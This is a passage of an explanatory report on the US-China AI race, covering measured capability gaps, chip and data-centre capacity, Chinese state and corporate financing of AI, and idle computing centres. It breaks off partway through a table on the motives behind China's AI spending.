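# The US-China AI race: state strategy, arms-race dynamics and Western investment

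## Who is competing, over what, and how far apart they are

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China to lead in artificial intelligence. Both governments regard leadership in AI as a source of economic and military power, and no third country comes close to either in building advanced systems. The research firm Rhodium Group reported in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) that the United States produced 45 notable AI models in 2025, China produced 31, and no other country reached ten.

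Companies build the AI models in both countries. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and Amazon also train large models. In China, the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu compete with younger laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Governments fund some of this work, buy its products and decide who may sell what to whom.

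The two governments describe their aims in AI differently, and it is disputed whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. President Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, places America "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The 2025 "AI+" plan from China's cabinet, the State Council, is mainly about use, with targets for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029. Rhodium calls those targets vague and takes them as a sign that China is competing more on deployment than on raw capability. But Chinese laboratories are still pursuing raw capability too. In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company still aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability.

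### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A developer trains such a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips. Compute is the term for this processing power.

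The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes them with machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that keep it supplied with data. According to Rhodium, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of that market, and America's Micron holds the rest.

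China's closest equivalent to Nvidia's AI chips is Huawei's Ascend line, which the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC manufactures on a 7-nanometre process. Lower numbers mean denser and more efficient circuits, and TSMC has more than eleven times as much capacity below 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have at 7. Rhodium calculates that in 2027 China could make the processor parts for 1.2 million Ascend chips on pessimistic assumptions and over 6 million on generous ones. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Memory may limit China's chip production before processors do, because US export controls bar the sale of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese buyers and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has yet to prove that it can produce it in quantity.

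The chips sit in data centres, which power, cool and connect them. In the United States, the big builders are hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres. Ownership in China is more mixed. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it, while state telecoms carriers own a third of the national total. Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100-megawatt facility in under twelve months and face few power constraints, labour shortages or public protests.

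China's largest surplus is in electricity. It has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and Rhodium finds that most of those plants run well under half the time. American developers have to wait for grid connections, permits and equipment, and Rhodium expects these bottlenecks to last through 2030.

Researchers are harder to count, and their supply depends partly on the supply of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models already had 800 billion active parameters, meaning those used to process any given piece of text, and that Chinese developers were stuck in the tens of billions for lack of compute. Liang blamed the same shortage for the gap in talent. A laboratory with few chips runs few experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the most ambitious people drift to laboratories with plenty of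 chips. All these inputs cost money, and American companies spent about ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025.

### From 2017 to December 2026

- **July 2017:** China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
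- **2023:** China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip and fibre-optic makers need, in what Rhodium calls an early response to the chip controls.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American systems.
- **January 2025:** Trump signed an order to "enhance America's global AI dominance", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).
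- **July 2025:** The White House issued America's AI Action Plan, with nearly a hundred federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.
- **August 2025:** The State Council launched the AI+ initiative.
- **October 2025:** China's Ministry of Commerce announced licence requirements for magnets made anywhere in the world with even traces of certain Chinese rare earths.
- **November 2025:** China put those requirements off for a year as part of a trade truce with Washington.
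- **June 2026:** Anthropic released its model Fable 5 and within days shut it off for all users, after someone found a way round its safeguards and export controls came into play.
- **July 2026:** President Xi Jinping restated China's support for open-source AI at the World AI Conference.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi ended a three-day summit in Washington with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
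- **September 2026:** Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
- **November 2026:** Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model to date.
- **December 2026:** Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest downloadable model from an American company.

### "Super intelligence" in American official texts

Since September 2026 the US government has called AI of every kind "Super Intelligence" (two words, capitalized) or "SI". This is easy to confuse with "superintelligence", one word, which researchers have long used for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains.

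Trump announced the rebranding of AI as "super intelligence" (SI) on 22 September (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Four days later, the White House said that Xi had also agreed on the term, according to CBS News. The White House's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the definition of SI as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans have set.

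The instruction to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not to statutes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the existing legal definitions of AI stand for now. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The new term is used inconsistently. The Department of Energy announced science grants to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence", but half of the twelve projects on its list have "AI" in their names. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. Federal grants for SI and officials' statements about winning in SI therefore refer to AI in general, not specifically to machines that outthink people.

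### How far behind Chinese models are

Most attempts to measure the gap compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed (or proprietary) models, which are available only through their developer's service. This comparison is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the US because leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights and leading American ones mostly do not.

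*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, hence the figure of about three months. Amazon's open-weight Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in downloadable models by roughly three months.

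The measured lag between Chinese and American models depends on the end date chosen. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, though the model had not changed. A lag measured to the current date grows by a day every day, then drops when the next strong Chinese model appears. Lags measured at release are a steadier basis for comparison. They were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3.

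The gap looks different when measured in points rather than days. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared, Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Someone who saw only that ranking would have concluded that China had nearly caught up.

The gap also varies with the skill tested. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The gap was about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On its broad index of capability, Epoch AI found a smaller average lag of four months between January and May 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security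 Institute's own cybersecurity tests showed a somewhat smaller gap than Epoch AI's. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Some of the spread in these estimates probably comes from the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with scored answers. When the questions are public, they can leak into training data, or developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This difference is the best reason to distrust the smallest estimates of the gap. It doesn't show that Chinese developers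 cheat, because a weaker model could also trail more on private tests if those tests are harder.

Old benchmarks also mislead because scores crowd together near the top. SemiAnalysis rescaled results so that the best score of each era equalled 100. In the early comparison, Meta's Llama-2 had 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had 94.1, nearly tying the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May of that year.

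Open-weight comparisons also leave out a Chinese company's best model if the company keeps it closed. Rhodium instead sorts models by country, using Epoch's broad index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. Every model that advanced the frontier in that time came from the United States.

None of these measures covers models that laboratories have not released, and Raschka notes that a laboratory may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. The baseline also leaves out models that only selected customers can use, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Rhodium describes the White House as setting terms for which trusted partners may have access to it. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, calls the result "one-way transparency" because the Americans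 can see weaknesses in Chinese systems that the Chinese cannot yet see themselves. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, so the true gap could in principle be smaller than the public one. But the American side has more compute and a stronger model already under restricted access, so three months looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate.

### Counting data centres

A more physical measure is the electrical capacity of each country's data centres. Everlyn and colleagues put the United States at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China at over 24, which is more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. They built the Chinese figure up from over 1,000 individual facilities, and it deserves more trust than most earlier published estimates, which differ from one another by a factor of fifteen. The Chinese figure excludes about 20 gigawatts with a delivery date and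 another 30 that developers have only announced.

By this count, America leads by a little over two to one. Its lead in AI compute is much larger. Epoch AI, cited by Rhodium, estimated that the United States held 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one.

The two figures date from more than a year apart and count different things. Gigawatts cover every sort of data centre, including those that store email and run shopping sites. China built many of its facilities for small tenants, and it has both high vacancy and a shortage of capacity fit for AI. A gigawatt also supports less computing in China, because Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's to do the same work. Rhodium forecasts that in 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the projected American capacity.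 Using the same ratio, it estimates that those centres, if fitted with Chinese hardware, would do the work of about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped ones. China could still match total American compute on that much power, if it had the chips.

A map of buildings also leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect these companies' overseas leases to approach 4 gigawatts by 2029, double the 2026 level. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of AI chips that the companies rent from Western cloud providers.

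### Layer by layer

Rhodium compares China with a group it calls the G7+, which consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. It treats AI as a stack of industries, from mines at the bottom to devices near the top, and converts market shares in each layer into a score.

| Layer | Rhodium's verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | Leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials |
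| Energy | China leads | Idle coal plants and fast-growing renewables |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Near-monopolies in design software and advanced chipmaking tools |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | Chinese providers almost absent from the global AI cloud market |
| AI models | Parity | Better American models, more downloads of Chinese ones |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | About 90% of new undersea cables in 2020–2024, but Huawei and ZTE strong in 5G |
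| Connected devices | China dominant | 47% of smartphone exports and 67% of laptop and tablet exports in 2023 |

Rhodium judges the two countries to be at parity in models, despite the months of lag in every test above, because it looks at adoption as well as performance. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 and American ones for 31%. Cheap models that a company can run on its own machines are popular, including with American firms. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI bill, partly by sending routine work to Chinese models. However, a download brings in little or no revenue, and a company can switch models far more easily than it can replace hardware. The parity verdict also does not hold for the hardest tasks.

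Market share is also a poor guide to how much damage a supplier could do. The trade in germanium, a by-product of zinc, is tiny, and China produces about 79% of the metal. Germanium is used in the cores of optical fibre, and one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. Restricting germanium supplies could delay data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

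Grouping the United States with the rest of the G7+ affects the comparison most, because China would look stronger against the United States alone. In semiconductors, where the G7+ is rated "dominant", Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea makes most of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make many of the machines. The United States could not supply that layer by itself. Rhodium considers China the only single country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack, though foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment that China buys.

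## How China's state and companies pay for AI

China's government sets the goals for AI and puts public money mainly into chips, servers and buildings. Companies, some of them state-owned, do most of the spending. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, projects that these companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is twice the 2025 figure and about 15 to 20% of the American level.

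### From the 2017 plan to the computing network

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries were to reach 10 trillion. The State Council did not commit a sum of its own. It wanted the market to lead, with public money guiding investment, so existing government investment funds would back AI projects, large companies would set up their own funds, and young AI firms would get tax relief.

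China passed the 2030 target five years early, according to official figures. *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% from the year before, with more than 6,200 companies. The figure depends on which companies officials count as "core", and Xinhua published it in an article rebutting talk of a bubble.

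The AI+ initiative of August 2025 covers manufacturing, healthcare, transport, communications and public administration, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Its brief passages on funding call for more fiscal and financial support, more long-term or "patient" capital, a larger role for government purchasing, and better rules for assessing state investors in AI. These rules matter because managers of state funds have tended to avoid risky start-ups for fear of being blamed for losses.

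The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, makes "embodied" AI, meaning robots and drones with AI built in, a national goal. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies.

For the same five years, planners have made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, the power grid, communications, underground pipes and logistics. *The computing network will add 4 trillion yuan of direct investment* (Liu, 2026) reports a July briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Officials put investment at more than 5 trillion yuan for the power grid, about 5 trillion for the pipes and 4 trillion for computing. The agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the six networks were meant to steady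 investment and raise domestic demand as well as improve security. Building AI data centres is therefore partly economic stimulus. The timing fits this purpose, because total investment in China fell in the first seven months of 2026 while investment in chips and information services rose sharply.

### How a goal becomes spending

The Chinese state funds AI most directly through government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city puts public money into an investment fund, brings in other investors and steers the fund towards industries favoured in state plans. State investors have led some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

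Most of this money goes into hardware. According to Huxiu's *An American think tank does the sums on Chinese AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the Rhodium study, guidance funds and other government platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023. Banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Direct government investment makes up about 30% of the total in AI cloud services. Private investors mostly fund the companies that build models. Huxiu attributes this partly to the fact that banks can accept servers as collateral, while most of a laboratory's value lies in the knowledge of a few hundred researchers.

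State banks are the second channel. Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies reached 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21.2% in a year, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. The total covers every kind of technology, so it is a poor measure of lending to AI. Supporters of the system argue that policy banks and guidance funds can wait longer for a return than private investors can. But Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024), in *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, found that China's economic slowdown had already heavily constrained the money available for industrial policy.

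Local governments do much of the building. They offer construction subsidies and "compute vouchers", which cover part of a customer's bill for processing power. Huxiu's *Beware a computing bubble* (2026) reports that this support drew in investors who knew little about the business. Huxiu's *500 AI computing centres* (2026) reports that officials also have an incentive to build, because their performance targets include money invested, racks installed and total rated computing power, while AI companies care about the cost of producing an answer. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI in their five-year plans. One county in Shandong planned a computing centre worth 1.5 billion yuan.

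China has continued to build data centres through 2026. State broadcaster CCTV counted more than 150 computing and data-centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of the year (*Good news! 4 trillion yuan!*, 2026). In August, Inner Mongolia signed 13 projects worth a combined 136 billion yuan. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reported that some big cities are now losing new data centres to towns and counties.

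Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A national data-centre plan that Bloomberg described in June 2026 would require at least 80% of chips to be Chinese. Such rules give Huawei and smaller chipmakers a guaranteed market, and some large projects have followed. By July the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips was in use, according to JRJ's *Computing network to add 4 trillion yuan in new five-year plan* (2026).

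Domestic chips raise the cost of computing, though. Phoenix Tech's *Liang Wenfeng's funding meeting* (2026) published a leaked transcript of the DeepSeek founder's May meeting with investors. In it, Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia. He would write off the Huawei chips over three years at most and Nvidia's over five. Supply is also short. Huxiu puts demand for domestic AI chips in 2026 at over 4.2 million and SMIC's output at about 2.6 million, a gap of roughly 40%.

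Leasing has become a common but risky way to pay for AI hardware. Finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time, helped fund 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026. One company in Sichuan raised cash by selling its chips to leasing firms and renting them back, then bought more chips. When it went bankrupt, 15 licensed lessors took losses. AI chips are much worse security than land because nobody knows what a used one will sell for in three years.

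### How well the state invests

The best evidence on government funds as investors comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared where government and private venture capital funds in China invest, how promising the companies looked beforehand and how those companies grew afterwards. They estimate that government funds invested about $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, roughly a fifth of it in AI.

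Government funds spread their money over more of the country than private funds did. They also chose companies that looked less promising, but these companies later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors often followed the state into a company, especially when the company had looked unpromising and its local government had backed it. The economists suggest that local officials know things about local firms that distant investors can't easily find out, and that private investors learn some of this by seeing where officials invest.

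This is decent evidence that the Chinese state doesn't just fund bad companies, but it doesn't prove that the state is good at choosing them. Weak companies have more room to grow, and a company with a government shareholder may find it easier to win government contracts. The data also end before the current boom. Having every province look for start-ups will turn up some good ones that investors in Beijing would miss, but the approach may not carry over to data centres, because provinces that all build computing centres end up competing for the same customers.

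Government provides a larger share of AI funding in China than in the United States. Recorded Future (2025), an intelligence company, judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments combined, but that private investment was far larger in America. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) puts private investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States.

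### Where companies find the money

Rhodium studied 13 companies: the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecoms carriers; the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators. It describes them all as publicly listed, although Huawei is not. Their combined capital expenditure on AI infrastructure grew by 33% in 2025. Rhodium projects growth of 103% in 2026 and 39% in 2027, which would take the total past 1.2 trillion yuan. ByteDance is not one of the 13, but Rhodium says its spending plan contributes most to this year's increase.

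The hyperscalers are now spending more than they bring in. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which is the cash left from their business after investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Part of the fall reflects payment in advance. Tencent's second-quarter accounts include about 51 billion yuan in AI-related prepayments, nearly as much as its capex for the quarter. But the hyperscalers' underlying businesses are also under strain. Over half of their revenue in 2025 depended on Chinese consumers, who are spending cautiously. Profit in Alibaba's e-commerce group fell by 44% in its 2026 financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

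Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the quarter to June while its net profit fell 75%, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The company then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for AI.

Large Chinese companies mostly fill the gap with bank loans and have barely used the bond market, which their American rivals now rely on. Rhodium argues that they prefer loans because banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors and readily accept data centres as collateral. The loans don't appear to be cheaper, since Tencent and Baidu pay about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds, while Tencent typically pays 2.8% on its long-term loans. ByteDance borrows abroad, and in September it reportedly raised $29.6 billion from about 30 banks.

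The younger laboratories have little cash or collateral, so they sell shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan from private investors and the stock market. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion to $50 billion over roughly the same period. Jiemian News' *Record of DeepSeek's funding meeting* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang and about 10 billion from Tencent.

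This funding could disappear quickly. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43% between late July and November, when Stan was writing. A private investor who values Moonshot at 50 times its annual revenue is betting that the company will list at a good price, which now looks less likely.

### What the models earn

Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue, which is current revenue from subscriptions and usage projected over twelve months. That is under 8% of this year's capex. ByteDance accounts for about $4 billion, Alibaba for $2.4 billion and Moonshot for $1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times the Chinese total.

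Chinese AI services can have many users and still earn little. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Chinese consumers expect such services to be free, and businesses can often download the models and run them elsewhere. Prices are also low, with a standard task costing between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, against $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best. The gap with American companies may narrow, as ByteDance began testing paid subscriptions for Doubao in May and DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

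Comparing revenue with capex makes the business look worse than it is, because a data centre serves customers for years and many of these facilities also run ordinary cloud services. Model revenue also leaves out what AI adds to other products. Tencent credits AI with part of a 22% rise in its advertising revenue in the second quarter, and the $10.7 billion includes none of that. But gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, has fallen at both listed laboratories. Zhipu's fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%.

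In the leaked meeting, Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train models as large as the biggest American ones. Training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). The meeting took place before the funding round closed, and Liang hoped to turn the new money into chips within six months, so DeepSeek's position may already have improved.

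So far, the supply of chips seems to have limited China's largest AI companies more than money has. Tencent's capital spending fell gradually in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, and spending across the industry jumped in 2026 as domestic chip production rose and access to Nvidia's H200 appeared to ease. For a laboratory like DeepSeek, the two limits are hard to separate, because scarcity also makes chips expensive. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, told the *New York Times* that finance would probably be "more decisive" in the long run.

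### Why the published totals differ

Several other totals for Chinese AI spending range from $70 billion to 4 trillion yuan, but they mostly measure different things.

The rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global. This is close to Rhodium's figure, though Moody's counts all capital spending and Rhodium only AI infrastructure. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May ByteDance alone was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion. The company would pay for much of it from its 2025 profit of about $50 billion.

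The 2 trillion yuan figure also came from Bloomberg, which reported in June on a five-year plan for a nationwide network of data centres. But according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had already given the number in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. It was their projection of the investment the programme would prompt from all sources. Trivium calls the sum "peanuts" because it comes to about $60 billion a year, while American hyperscalers will spend $760 billion in 2026.

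The 4 trillion yuan figure is also a projection, not a budget or a promise of public money. Jiang attributed it to unnamed "relevant institutions" and said companies would do most of the investing.

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), Rhodium Group | 2026 | AI infrastructure capex of major Chinese companies |
| $140–165 billion a year, Moody's | 2026 and 2027 | All capex of leading technology companies |
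| Up to $70 billion, Bloomberg | 2026 | One company's capex, as discussed in May |
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | Expected investment in a national data-centre network, from all sources |
| 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) | 2026–2030 | Outside estimate of new direct investment in the computing network, mostly by companies |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same data centres two or three times. Some are also hard to reconcile. Rhodium's projections for 2026 and 2027 alone come to more than 2.1 trillion yuan, over half the NDRC's estimate for all five years. Either the NDRC's figure leaves out some of what Rhodium counts, such as data centres abroad, or it is too low.

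ByteDance's $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan, also barely fits within Rhodium's total. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year. If they spend the same amount in the second half, the four companies' combined spending will reach about 885 billion. That would leave under 50 billion of Rhodium's total for the telecoms carriers, Huawei and everyone else, yet China Mobile alone spent 15.6 billion on its computing network in the first six months. Rhodium has probably assumed a smaller sum for ByteDance or excluded some of the others' capex as unrelated to AI.

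The Rhodium and Moody's figures are the most useful for comparing China with the United States, because they cover similar spending by companies in both countries. Rhodium compares its $139 billion figure for China with about $800 billion of American data-centre investment in 2026, a ratio of nearly six to one. Moody's expects over $785 billion from six American companies, which gives about the same ratio. The ten-to-one ratio for 2025 probably rests on a different count, so the difference between the two ratios is not good evidence that China is catching up fast. Chinese spending is only doubling, so both ratios could be right only if American spending had grown by less than a fifth, which is hard to believe during a boom.

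China does get more building for its money, because land and construction are cheaper. Its chips, on the other hand, are less efficient.

### Idle centres and unsuitable chips

Much of China's AI computing capacity sits idle. In 2025, customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours that the country's AI computing centres could have supplied, or 36.8%, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Yet the best centres are full. Economic Daily's *How to resolve a compute famine alongside idle compute* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive told investors that hardly a chip in the company's cloud was idle, and that one leading model developer stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of capacity. At an industry summit in November, the manager of a Shanghai network company called the coexistence of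 surplus and shortage "the real problem" (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

Much larger claims about idle capacity should be read with caution. Huxiu's *China's computing glut is a false problem* (2026) traces one popular figure, that 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle, to a report by JPMorgan, and objects that it mixes ordinary data centres with AI ones. "Utilisation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of time that machines are on, or how hard the chips work while they run.

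Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud puts average use of AI chips below 30%. This estimate multiplies the share of their rated speed that chips deliver, about 60%, by the load they carry, about half of the maximum. Only the low load reflects a lack of customers, so a fully loaded centre with the same software would still score about 60%. At the end of June, 71.4% of racks were occupied. Everlyn and colleagues call the belief that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. The 36.8% figure is the best single measure of demand because it compares hours used with hours available, but it averages full centres with nearly empty ones.

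Guo (2026), in *Making 500 computing centres useful and profitable*, breaks the average down:

- **By owner:** The three state telecoms carriers make money on computing and the big cloud companies are close to doing so. Most of the idle capacity belongs to local state-owned platforms, older data centres and small operators.
- **By chip:** Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run close to full, while most of those with lesser brands sit idle.
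- **By region:** Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing power and 11% of the demand. The east has 55.9% of the computing power and 74% of the demand.

The regional mismatch comes partly from a shift in demand from training models to answering users. Planners put data centres in the west because electricity and land are cheap there, and distance matters little for training. It matters more when a user is waiting for an answer. Signals from some regions take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the most demanding uses need a response within about 5 milliseconds. Western locations can still be viable, however. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has cheap power and is close to Beijing, had 12.5 gigawatts of data centres running or planned by June, and large technology companies are moving in.

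Chip problems are harder to fix, because a company that has written its software for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, must rework and retest it before running it on another brand of chip, and smaller Chinese chipmakers offer little help. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also lists software compatibility among the reasons that low- and mid-tier capacity goes unused. The rules on domestic chips make the problem worse, because a local government can satisfy them with chips that no customer wants. Some of this unused capacity can be recovered. At one centre that Economic Daily describes, use rose above 80% after the chip supplier sent engineers to tune the system.

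Losses are growing at data centres elsewhere. One centre in western China with about a thousand chips costs over 30 million yuan a year to run. Fewer than half of its racks hold servers, and those servers run at under 30% of capacity. The NDRC has tightened controls on new large centres. Economic Daily has urged officials to go further by requiring projects to have signed customers before approval, and by giving vouchers to users instead of subsidies to builders.

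On 25 November 2026, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its officials, accused local governments of scrambling for an "entry ticket" to the AI boom. The article, carried in JRJ's *Study Times: Avoid a headlong rush in computing supply* (2026), says that many of them secured land and resources first, then bought chips without working out who would use them. Local state-owned companies ended up with low- and mid-grade chips that cannot keep up with large models. If the computing centres never find customers, the newspaper warns, their owners will face lasting debt problems that could spread to the financial system. The article also repeated a warning against disorderly expansion that Xi had given in Inner Mongolia on 16 October, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*. *Study Times* expects the industry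 to keep growing and does not call for less computing power overall, but it wants the market to have the main say in where the next centres go.

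## Whether Chinese AI investment is meant to challenge American dominance

Ministries, provinces, banks and companies all fund Chinese AI, and they don't all want the same thing. The spending has four common explanations. China may want to displace the United States as the leading power, to protect itself in case Washington cuts off its supplies, or to raise productivity at home. Or its companies may expect to make money. Each explanation leads to different predictions about where the money goes.

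| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Spending near the American level, pooled in a few frontier projects that guard their results | Scattered spending and published results |
| Insurance | Money for whatever foreigners could withhold, even if Chinese AI gets worse for a while | Reliance on American chips by choice |
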